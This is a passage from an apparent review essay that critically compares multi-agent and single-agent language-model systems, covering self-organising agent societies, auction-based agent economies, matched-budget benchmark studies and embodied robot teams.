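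In the removal tests, Dochkina removed a random agent or a central "hub" agent from a group of 32, or replaced the model behind a quarter of the agents. Quality recovered within one round each time. But if 8 agents do as well as 64, 31 should do as well as 32. All agents were connected to all others, so the hub had no more connections than any other agent. A scheme that assigned subtasks to agents according to their skills had the highest resilience score. The tests therefore show that the groups had plenty of redundancy, but not that their members reorganised themselves.

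The Sequential protocol is slow because every agent waits for the one before it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by giving agents a shared list of tasks and a shared record of findings. An agent claims any open task, posts what it learns for others to build on, and moves on. This is a simple form of stigmergy. Mao and colleagues report that this method makes long tasks faster and more accurate.

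### Machines left behind in a shared world

Ants, the standard example of stigmergy, are simple compared with the colony they build. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that the agents in a language-model collective are already complicated, with memory, tools and a great deal of social knowledge. It regards this as a useful reversal, because researchers can read what the agents write to one another even though each agent is opaque. The reversal also makes the results harder to explain, because language models, unlike ants, have been trained on text about division of labour.

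Buehler tried the idea on music before turning to technology. In *MusicSwarm* (Buehler, 2025), identical copies of a model are each responsible for one bar of a piece. They leave cues about harmony, rhythm and structure for the others and respond to the cues they find. The models' parameters stay fixed, so any coherence between the bars has to come from these cues and from what the model had already learned about music.

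In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler extended the approach to hundreds of agents in a simulated world called SwarmWorld. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the agents start out identical and see only their immediate surroundings. They build artefacts from available materials and write programs, called controllers, to operate them. The artefacts stay where they are, so another agent can find one, read its controller and run it again. Most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing artefact, rather than through conversation.

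At the end, the experimenters remove the agents and expose the artefacts to disturbances the agents had never seen. This is a good test because a badly built artefact fails in the simulator, whereas Dochkina's judge may rate a plan highly because it is well written.

Without being assigned roles, some agents became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators. Agents changed roles as the society's technology matured. Downes (2026) quotes the paper's description of lasting "technological neighborhoods", with a few local hubs and some agents that connected neighbourhoods.

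Pal, Wang and Buehler compared these societies with a best-of-N baseline of isolated agents. The societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest artefact. In a passage quoted by Downes, they call this a "bounded form of swarm advantage".

This split makes sense. Suppose a machine needs five parts, and an agent takes a day to invent each one. An agent working alone needs five days, but five agents that can see one another's inventions could have all the parts after one day if they happen to choose different ones. For finding one outstanding design, however, agents working separately have many independent chances, whereas agents that copy one another may all settle on the same mediocre idea. Breadth is also harder to compare fairly. A whole society will usually build more kinds of things than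 its best member would alone, so it should be compared with the combined output of all the isolated agents.

Agents can specialise without influencing one another. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on a separate copy of an island. They started from identical conditions but took up different activities. All but one recorded a jumping technique in their notes, and that one never set foot on a raised platform. Presumably, small accidents early on can shape an agent's notes, which then shape what it does next. The fact that roles in SwarmWorld changed with the state of the shared technology is therefore better evidence of self-organisation than the existence of different roles.

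### Three agents and a fading notebook

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied what happens when traces decay, whereas traces in SwarmWorld last. Their system runs three agents in cycles. Each agent starts a cycle with no memory of earlier ones and learns only that it is "a curious and creative agent", that it should explore and play, and that it should continue its work. It can send messages to the others and read or write entries in a shared store, but it may write no more than 5,000 characters per cycle.

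After every cycle, a program corrupts letters and digits in old messages and entries. The probability of corruption follows an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*t* − 10)))

Here *t* is an entry's age in cycles. The probability is about 3% after 3 cycles and 50% after 10. When it passes 95%, after about 16 cycles, the program deletes the entry. An idea can survive longer only if an agent reads it in time and writes it down again.

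Jones and Hauert ran the system ten times for 100 cycles. Five runs used one Claude, one Kimi and one Gemini model, and the other five used two Kimi models and one Gemini. Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about as much as a novel. The groups developed three ways of managing the store:

- Accumulators kept adding to a few large entries. Between 38% and 52% of what they read from the store was corrupted.
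- Writers created new entries in each cycle, following a fixed pattern such as a scene, a reflection and a status report. They read them in the next cycle, when only a little had decayed.
- Explorers created hundreds of entries with long descriptive names and often never read the contents. The names themselves did not decay while the entry existed, so a list of them served as a memory.

The explorers' method ingeniously uses a gap in the rules. Other habits have simpler origins. Every group put cycle numbers in its entry names, probably because the instructions gave the current cycle number. Some differences between members came from the models. For instance, Claude checked its inbox in about 90% of cases and Gemini in about 25%.

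Jones and Hauert first tested long-range coherence by looking for invented words, names and phrases that appeared in only one run, which excludes the stock names that language models tend to choose. A term counted as lasting if it appeared at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than 10. Several names met this standard, and some remained in use for almost the whole run. One group kept returning to "Aetheria", "Lyra" and "Kael". The filter was imperfect, since the lists also include "User", "Earth" and "Unlike", but the names are good evidence that agents repeatedly kept ideas from being lost.

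For the second test, Jones and Hauert cut each run's text into pieces of 1,000 characters and used another model to turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then looked for sequences of similar pieces that recurred in the same order more than 15 cycles apart. All ten runs contained more of these sequences than shuffled versions of the same text. But a group that writes a scene, a reflection and a status report in every cycle would also pass, even if its stories had nothing in common. The runs also contained more recurring sequences than the novels used for comparison, which may reflect repetition as well as coherence.

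Jones and Hauert call the result culture, in the anthropologist Dan Sperber's sense of ideas that survive because people keep reconstructing them. They acknowledge that they ran few trials and none without decay, so they cannot say whether decay caused the behaviour. It is also unclear whether the group was necessary. When they asked the same models to write a long text within a single context, the models refused or fell into repetitive loops, but they had no notebook. A fairer baseline would call one model three times per cycle and give it the same decaying notebook. If that model preserved its stories equally well, the result could be attributed to the notebook rather than the group.

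### An economy of weak agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that earn money and must pay for the right to act. All agents run on the same model with fixed parameters but have different prompts, which describe when an agent should offer its services and what it should then do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and some wealth.

At every step, the agents check whether the current situation matches their speciality. Among those that want to act, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If its action earns a reward, it keeps the reward. An agent's profit from one action is therefore

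profit = *b*′ + *r* − *b*

where *b* is its own bid, *b*′ is the bid of the agent that acts next and *r* is the reward. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 3 and a verifier 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the verifier. The verifier pays 4 and receives the reward of 10. Their profits are 1, 1 and 6. The planner earns something although it never touches the final answer, because it left the problem in a state that another agent was willing to pay for.

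If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4. Agents also pay a regular rent, so an agent that is useless or never acts eventually goes bankrupt and disappears. New agents take its place, some with a slightly altered version of a wealthy agent's prompt and others with a corrected version of a bankrupt agent's prompt. A newcomer bids slightly more than its competitors, so it gets at least one chance to act. After training, the population and its bids stay fixed for the test.

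Roles are partly assigned in these experiments. On the mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues started with planners, executors and verifiers. For a task about reducing the cost of moving data between computers, the project page for *Economy of Minds* lists six initial roles, but the auction decides who acts and in what order. The agents therefore organise the order of work themselves, while their roles are assigned at first and then change through selection. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), six research agents also start with assigned roles, but an agent that leaves may write its successor's role.

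### What the market adds to one agent

Qi and colleagues report that their economy beats "stronger monolithic baselines". In the main comparisons, these baselines run on the same model as the weak agents, but they may use every tool or write answers of any length, while each weak agent has only one tool or a short length limit. The comparison therefore tests whether trading can make up for these restrictions, not whether small models can replace a large one.

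On a set of mathematics problems, a trained economy of Llama 3.1 8B agents solved 43.9% on average, fewer than the 51.9% solved by the same model working alone. The best run solved 57.0%, up from 15.9% before training. On questions about company finances, the economy averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools and 50.0% for a system of complete agents that learn from one another's experience. In chip design, it reduced a measure of energy use and delay to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent.

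In the finance experiment, the average fell to 26.0% when Qi and colleagues stopped replacing failed agents with corrected ones, and to 33.5% when they stopped copying successful agents. It fell only to 48.0% when they removed the auction. Most of the economy's benefit seems to come from repeatedly rewriting prompts and keeping those that work, which a developer could also do with a single agent's prompt.

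These comparisons do not hold the number of tokens equal. In the economy, an agent calls the model every time it checks whether to bid. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports societies of 10 to 17 agents, so a single step may require 10 to 17 short calls before any agent acts. The economy might still do better with equal tokens on some tasks, but its average on the mathematics problems makes this unlikely for those problems.

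One result does favour specialists. Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to all the tools to the finance economy, to see whether it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly, but soon only one generalist was left, and two kinds of specialist had grown to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled up with broad instructions, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise. This is a good argument for short, specific instructions but a weaker one against monolithic models, because one such model ran every agent.

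Markets of this kind can also collapse. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tested a network of translators that pass a text from one language to the next. When each link had only one agent, an agent in the middle was often the only possible buyer of the preceding work (a monopsony). It had no reason to pay enough to cover the earlier agents' costs, so they dropped out and the market failed. The market recovered when several agents competed for each link. Coordination by price therefore requires spare agents, which a designer would not need if they assigned the translations directly.

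### A rule learned for the whole swarm

The earlier experiments relied on whatever a language model already knew about working with others. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to be a member of a swarm. Every agent uses the same learned rule to choose an action, a message and whether to change its commitment, based on what it sees. Each agent sees its own information, its current commitment and recent traces from its neighbours, but no names, roles or group size.

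The model first learned to imitate a GPT-4o teacher that was given the same local view. It then learned to make the same decision regardless of the order or labels of its neighbours, and to predict how its surroundings would change. Traces fade like an ant's scent trail, and a message loses some of its remaining lifetime each time an agent passes it on.

In one benchmark, each agent holds a private piece of the information the group needs. With 64 agents, Waggle solved 58.2% of the tasks, compared with 43.7% for the best alternative and 15.0% for a hand-written rule. Agents that could not communicate solved 11.7%. The benchmark splits up the information by design, so the result gives little evidence of how well a single agent would do if it could read all the pieces.

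Zou and colleagues also tested whether a group can drop an outdated choice, which was a problem in the voting games. When new evidence contradicted an established commitment, Waggle's agents replaced it with a supported one in 88.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for a version trained only to imitate. However, this ability is partly built in. Recovery fell sharply when the researchers removed the fixed software that detects conflicts or lets agents withdraw a commitment.

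### Which of the four marks appear

There is some evidence that Waggle's learned rule adapts to new tasks and topologies. Without further training, it solved 61% of a new set of coordination problems, including choosing a leader and assigning colours so that no two neighbours match. The handwritten rule solved 55%, so the learned rule's advantage is modest.

Evidence for collective resilience is weaker. Dochkina's groups had more members than they needed, and the market replaces bankrupt agents only during training. None of these experiments tested resilience as Wang and Liu define it, by removing agents with essential skills and then giving the remaining members an unfamiliar task.

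Collective scalability means that larger groups can handle harder tasks, but most of the results are evidence against it. Waggle's success rate fell from 86.3% with 16 agents to 58.2% with 64 and about 48% with 128. Faldor and colleagues' four agents had beaten the dragon in Minecraft, but Tyson (2026) reported in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* that teams of 50 became paralysed by bureaucracy.

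Self-assembly has the best support, especially from SwarmWorld, where identical agents formed neighbourhoods and took up different kinds of work. But the designers always gave the agents something to organise around, such as lasting artefacts, an auction or a fixed order of turns. Dochkina's Shared groups were given the least to organise around, and they scored lowest.

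## Comparisons of one agent with several at equal cost

Most experiments in which agents choose their own roles do not show how well a single agent would have done with the same resources. Groups usually use more tokens, and that alone can improve results. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If three copies answer separately and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 64.8% of the time. Comparing the three copies with one could make this gain of almost five points look like the result of teamwork, even though the copies did not communicate.

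A matched budget rules this out, but researchers match different things. Tran and Kiela limit thinking tokens, which a model writes while it reasons, but do not count the tokens it reads. This favours groups, because every member has to read the question and often the other members' messages. Kim and colleagues limit the total number of reasoning steps. If the models differ in size, equal token counts do not mean equal computation, since a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly four times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion.

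Systems given the same token limit may also use different amounts of it. Tran and Kiela allowed up to 10,000 thinking tokens for each question from the MuSiQue set. A single agent running on the model Qwen3 used 1,462 on average, while a group of separate workers used 6,230. The single agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly and the group 24.5%.

### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, made the broadest comparison. Its latest version covers 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and an arrangement of agents. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One arrangement is a single agent, and the other four are groups:

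- Independent: The agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: An orchestrator divides the task, checks the agents' results and combines them.
- Decentralised: All agents exchange messages in rounds of debate and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send one another some messages.

All five had the same tools, task prompts and overall limit on reasoning steps. For each benchmark, the table shows the average success rate of the single agents and of the most successful kind of group. The last column gives the change relative to the single agents' rate, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as 80.8% rather than 28 percentage points.

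| Task | Single agent | Best group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

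In PlanCraft, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, and independent groups did 70% worse. The average change over all benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3%. The table makes groups look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because it lists the best kind of group for each benchmark after the results were known, whereas a developer has to choose in advance. Choosing independent agents for web research would have reduced performance by 35%.

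Kim and colleagues use records of what the agents did to explain the contrast between finance and planning. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised group split the task among three agents, giving one the recipe, another the inventory and the third the crafting. Only the third agent did anything necessary, because looking up the recipe takes no time and everyone could already see the inventory.

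In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news about a merger, then the company's filings, and examined neither in depth. In the group, one agent studied news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on the business, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Kim and colleagues give finance and PlanCraft almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42). The difference in results seems to depend on whether the parts of a task can be done independently, which fits Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' theoretical results.

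### The price of coordination

A group has to divide its budget among its members and also pay for their messages. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns per task, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. The extra messages in hybrid groups brought no higher success. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* taken by *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, this gives about 157 turns. An average attempt in the study used 4,800 reasoning tokens, which would be about 31 per turn, compared with 667 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each turn has too little reasoning.

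That limit is doubtful because the curve doesn't account for how the agents work together, even though three agents took 11.4 turns when working independently and 26.1 when debating. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents.

Mistakes are another drawback of groups. An independent agent's error goes straight into the joint result, whereas in a centralised group the orchestrator has a chance to catch it. Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Independent groups failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53.4%. Centralised groups failed about as often as single agents.

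Kim and colleagues regard falling returns as their most robust finding. Once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to do harm. The idea is that a good agent leaves few mistakes for others to correct, while coordination costs as much as before. They derive the figure from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*z*

Here *z* is the single agent's accuracy, in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *z* = 0.17, an accuracy of about 45%. This threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

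The 45% figure is only a rule of thumb. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number also loses statistical significance when Kim and colleagues account for having data from only six benchmarks. The coefficient that remains significant shows that systems of every kind do better where a single agent does well, which is not the same as falling returns. Office work is an exception, because decentralised groups gained a little there even though single agents already solved 63% of the tasks.

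Office work is also hard to reconcile with another of Kim and colleagues' explanations, that groups are poorly suited to tasks with many tools because each agent has too little budget left to handle them. The office tasks involve sixteen tools, the most of any benchmark in the study.

### How far the scaling study can be trusted

The full regression has 20 parameters and explains only about 37% of the variation in success among combinations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. They seem more useful for choosing an arrangement. Choosing with the full regression identified the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% when choosing by the model's ability alone. However,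 those cases came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues had trouble predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched, but report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised groups. Both succeeded about equally often, so the centralised groups apparently used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the matching did not cover their messages. If so, the losses in planning are worse than they look, and some of the gain in finance may have come from extra computing.

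The study does not test self-organisation directly, because its designers fixed all four group structures. The decentralised groups come closest, since they have no leader. They had the highest average success rate of all five arrangements, 47.7% against 46.6% for single agents, but took 3.6 times as many turns. Kim and colleagues leave open whether larger groups would begin to specialise by themselves. The study also has no best-of-N baseline, since its independent groups join their outputs together without favouring good answers over bad ones.

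### One chain of reasoning against five group designs

Tran and Kiela tested a narrower kind of task, in which the data processing argument should favour a single agent. Multi-hop questions require several facts in a row. To find out where the architect of a certain theatre went to school, for instance, one first has to find out who the architect was. Tran and Kiela used two sets of such questions, FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue, and four models from three families: Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They compared a single agent with five designs:

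- Sequential: A planner splits the question into steps. Workers take them in turn, each reading the earlier results, and another agent states the final answer.
- Subtasks: A planner splits the question into independent parts, and the workers handle them at the same time.
- Roles: Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each consider the whole question.
- Debate: Two agents answer, then criticise each other's answers, and a judge chooses between the results.
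- Ensemble: Several agents answer separately, and a judge chooses the best answer. This is a form of best-of-N.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
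| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every token limit except the smallest. Its lead over the best group is three points at 1,000 tokens and close to zero at 10,000. The groups therefore need far more tokens to reach the same average.

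The result at 100 tokens is a weaker exception than it seems. A model can hardly reason in so few tokens, and Gemini does not keep strictly to the limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens rose from 84 as a single agent to 281 as a sequential group, and its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 65.4%. The Qwen and DeepSeek models kept to the limit, and for them debate was only about two points ahead of a single agent, compared with eight points in the table.

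Groups also did better in some cases that the averages don't show. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate solved 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions at 5,000 tokens, while the standard single agent solved 41.9%. A single agent that Tran and Kiela required to first list and weigh several interpretations of the question reached 45.5%, which is statistically tied with debate. At 1,000 tokens, however, debate scored 44.4%, while the two versions of the single agent scored 41.3% and 41.4%. Tran and Kiela's conclusion that one agent is always best or tied above the smallest budget therefore holds for the averages but not for every model and set of questions.

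Such exceptions are hard to interpret because nobody outside Google can check how much reasoning Gemini actually does. At the 10,000-token limit, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, but its visible reasoning came to only about 359. Tran and Kiela could match the budgets they requested but could not ensure that the actual computation was equal.

The paper's analysis of mistakes suggests why one agent tends to win. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential group. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This helped when the single agent had overlooked the right one, but the group also drifted from the question more easily. In 23 of the 124 cases, the group wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but did not give it as its final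 answer. A perfect judge choosing between the two systems' answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Choosing between two runs of a single agent would probably produce some of that gain too.

### Damaged reasoning

Under Tran and Kiela's theory, a group can outperform a single agent if that agent cannot make good use of its context. To test this, they let Qwen3 reason for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the written reasoning, and had the model answer from the damaged text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still scored higher than the sequential group, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the group scored higher, 22.5% to 20.0%. The group's lead was smaller, 23.1% to 22.0%, when they blanked out 70% of the words instead.

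The single agent stayed ahead under other kinds of damage, both when Tran and Kiela deleted 70% of the words and when they inserted 30 irrelevant sentences. Misleading text seems to reduce its performance more than missing text does.

The prediction therefore holds, but only under severe damage. Developers would normally find another way to fix an agent whose reasoning consists mostly of random tokens. The group's accuracy also hardly changed between mild and heavy replacement, probably because its members passed on a written result after each step and the damage affected only the reasoning behind those results. If so, the group benefited mainly from having undamaged results to work from.

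### Small models with a good notebook

In Tran and Kiela's experiments, neither single agents nor groups could look anything up. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where tools matter. Its team of agents runs on Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator plans the work and assigns jobs to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, which cannot communicate with one another. One task required finding out who recorded *Never Too Loud*, in which city that act got together, and which castle stands there. Without tools, the small model guessed the Tower of London. The team made five searches, found that the performer was the Toronto band Danko Jones, and correctly answered Casa Loma.

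The single agent used for comparison was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and direct access to the tools. When the team's orchestrator and the large agent could both reason before acting, the team and the large agent each scored 23.0% on GAIA, a benchmark for tool use. The team did better on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by 55.0% to 45.0%, and slightly worse on three other tests. According to the abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference page, small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents, but these figures do not support that claim. When every member of the team reasoned, the team scored 24.8% on GAIA, answering three more of the 165 questions correctly than the large agent.

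Even a tie with the large agent is a good result for a model a quarter of its size. On the same hardware, the team took 8.5 seconds per question, while the large agent took 34.3. The team also used about 43% fewer tokens than a single small agent with the same tools. At roughly equal accuracy, these differences in time and tokens favour the group more clearly than any comparison in Kim and colleagues' study.

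But the saving comes mainly from how the team keeps its records. At every step, the single agents reread the whole history, including all tool outputs, while the orchestrator reads only a short summary of it. A single agent could also keep such a summary, but Żywot and colleagues did not test one that did.

The results on AIME, the team's clearest win, suggest that one small agent with a structured record did the work, and that the record mattered more than the team. Once the orchestrator could reason, it made no tool calls on these problems, so its helpers had nothing to do. Without the record, its score fell from 55.0% to 36.7%, the same as the small model scored alone without tools. Removing the programmer raised the score to 60.0%.

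The helpers' ability hardly mattered on GAIA either. The small orchestrator scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues' workers carried out long searches by themselves, while each of Żywot and colleagues' helpers made one short call and returned the result. A developer who wants to save money on a team therefore has to know which agents make the difficult decisions.

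### Searching in several directions

Groups have a better chance of beating a single agent on open-ended problems, which have no known best solution. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) observe in *SwarmResearch* that a coding agent left to improve a program for hours soon settles on one approach and then only polishes it. Its context fills with small refinements of that approach, and it keeps only the best version of the program, discarding alternatives that might have become better later.

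In SwarmResearch, an agent called the Shepherd starts many search agents from different versions of the program. Some begin with an empty context and look for a new approach. Others inherit an earlier agent's history and refine its solution. The Shepherd reads summaries of all the attempts but must not tell the agents which ideas to try, because that would narrow the search.

Virk and colleagues tested SwarmResearch on 15 problems from mathematics, computer systems and programming contests, such as packing circles into a given space. On 13 of them, it beat or roughly matched the better of two rival methods. One rival, EvoX, has a language model repeatedly modify earlier solutions. The other, CORAL, consists of four coding agents with a shared memory. SwarmResearch and CORAL could each spend $50 per problem, while EvoX stopped after 100 rounds, which cost $23.50 on average. Each method ran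 only once per problem, and some differences are tiny. In circle packing, for example, SwarmResearch scored 2.635996 and CORAL 2.635985.

The comparison with CORAL bears on self-organisation, because CORAL's agents decide for themselves what to work on. SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten problems, tied on two and lost on three, one of them by a negligible margin. Virk and colleagues explain that when CORAL's agents see that one of them has a strong solution, they all start improving it. SwarmWorld's societies may have had a similar weakness. SwarmResearch uses a coordinator to preserve the variety that a self-organising group tends to lose, so the result supports using groups of agents, but with a structure assigned to them.

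Virk and colleagues compared SwarmResearch with a single agent only in a case study, in which the task was to make a language model generate text faster. After about 12 hours, a single coding agent had made it 1.80 times as fast as plain generation, CORAL 2.26 times and SwarmResearch 4.58 times. However, SwarmResearch also had an earlier run of about 11 hours to analyse the problem, and its solution lowered the model's accuracy from 65.8% to 60.6%, while the single agent's did not lower it. SwarmResearch's biggest improvement came from processing several texts at once, a well-known technique that neither the single agent's solution nor CORAL's used. One of SwarmResearch's agents added it after starting again from the original program.

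In another test, Virk and colleagues fixed the total at 60 attempts and divided them between parallel agents and successive rounds in five ways, from 5 agents with 12 rounds each to 30 agents with two. The best of these divisions had ten or more agents on four of five problems, but the 30-agent division was not the best on any problem. A coordinator that could change the division during the run beat the best fixed division on four problems, though it ran on a stronger model than the agents doing the search.

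This is reasonable evidence that open-ended search benefits from many fresh starts, but weaker evidence that it needs a group of agents. The test did not include one agent with 60 rounds, or one that occasionally cleared its context and returned to the original program. Such an agent would take longer because it could not try several things at once, but it might find equally good solutions with the same number of tokens.

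### Conversation inside one model

Groups are supposed to contribute disagreement and checking, among other things. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the scaling study, argue that a single model can disagree with itself and check its own work. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In their view, the best chains resemble a conversation between people with different characters and expertise.

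Part of the evidence comes from a comparison of two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another language model checked the chains of thought for signs of conversation. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain changes of perspective. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's chain contained an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 reached a wrong answer without any such objection.

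Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether such behaviour improves reasoning by intervening in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They located a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then had the model play Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised the success rate from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered the rate to 23.8%.

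The pattern clearly affects reasoning, but it is less clear that this is because it is conversational. When Kim, Lai and colleagues strengthened a random conversational pattern instead, the model did only about four points better than with a random non-conversational pattern. The pattern for surprise also made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often, which would help in Countdown whether or not the reasoning resembled a conversation. A person doing a sum alone might also mutter "wait, that's not right", so what is described as a "society" may be partly self-correction.

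The training experiments are better evidence that something like interaction is useful. When small models were rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting, their outputs began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective. Models that first learned from dialogues then improved faster than models that first learned from monologues, especially early in training.

These results give advocates of collectives some support on the mechanism, since differences of view seem to help and can develop without a designer. However, the study favours one agent over several, because all the voices share a single context and so form a single-agent system. The study may also explain why debate helped so little in most of Tran and Kiela's tests, if their reasoning models were already generating a debate within their own reasoning.

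AgentArk, a method from February 2026, deliberately moves interaction into a single model through distillation, training the model to reproduce what several agents work out together. The group's computation then happens mainly during training, and each later use requires only one agent. The group serves as a source of training material, much like AdA's practice partners, but the better the distillation works, the less reason there is to run the group afterwards.

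## Teams of embodied agents in simulation and on robots

A developer can often replace several text agents with one, but a physical task may require several robots. A table that takes four robots to carry still takes four if a single model controls them all. The dispute is then about how many models should make the decisions, and how much they should arrange among themselves.

### What a body adds

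A robot can sense only part of its surroundings, so its teammates may be able to supply information it lacks. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a drone helps a ground vehicle reach a target. A vehicle working alone succeeded in 12.0% of attempts. The pair succeeded in 65.0% when the drone provided an overhead picture, and in 77.0% when it also marked the vehicle and the target on the picture. Most of the gain seems to come from the drone's view rather than its marks. However, an attempt counted as a success if either robot arrived, so the drone may sometimes have reached the target by itself.

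Robots also get in each other's way. Two robots that reach for the same cup may collide, whereas two text agents that edit the same paragraph waste some tokens. To hand over an object, robots have to be in the same place at the same time. Carrying something together is harder still. In *Heave-Ho*, humanoid robots carry boxes and tables. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a late lift tilts the load and that one robot stepping alone pulls its partner off balance.

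The world also keeps moving while a model thinks. Dong and colleagues estimate the time a decision takes as

*T* ≈ *N*(*m* + *u* + *c*)

where *N* is the number of calls to the model, and *m*, *u* and *c* are the times that each call spends on the model, on tools and on the network. In a team with a leader, the members report, the leader replies and the members choose their actions, which takes at least three calls in a row. GPT-6 Astra needed 6.46 seconds per decision in Chen and colleagues' tests, so such a team would stand still for about 19 seconds before each move.

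Many simulators hide this delay by pausing during every call. In RT-Safe, a test that Dong and colleagues cite, agents completed slightly more tasks when the world kept running (94.1%) than when it paused (91.3%). But collisions became 12.3 times as frequent, and the share of tasks finished without a safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

### One to five agents in a simulated home

In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the size and organisation of embodied teams under controlled conditions. The agents work in VirtualHome, a simulator of ordinary flats, on 96 tasks of eight kinds, such as setting the dinner table or putting food in the fridge. Each task requires them to bring two to seven objects to the right place. An agent sees four pictures of its surroundings (front, back, left and right). It can walk, open containers, and pick up or put down objects, holding up to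 two at a time.

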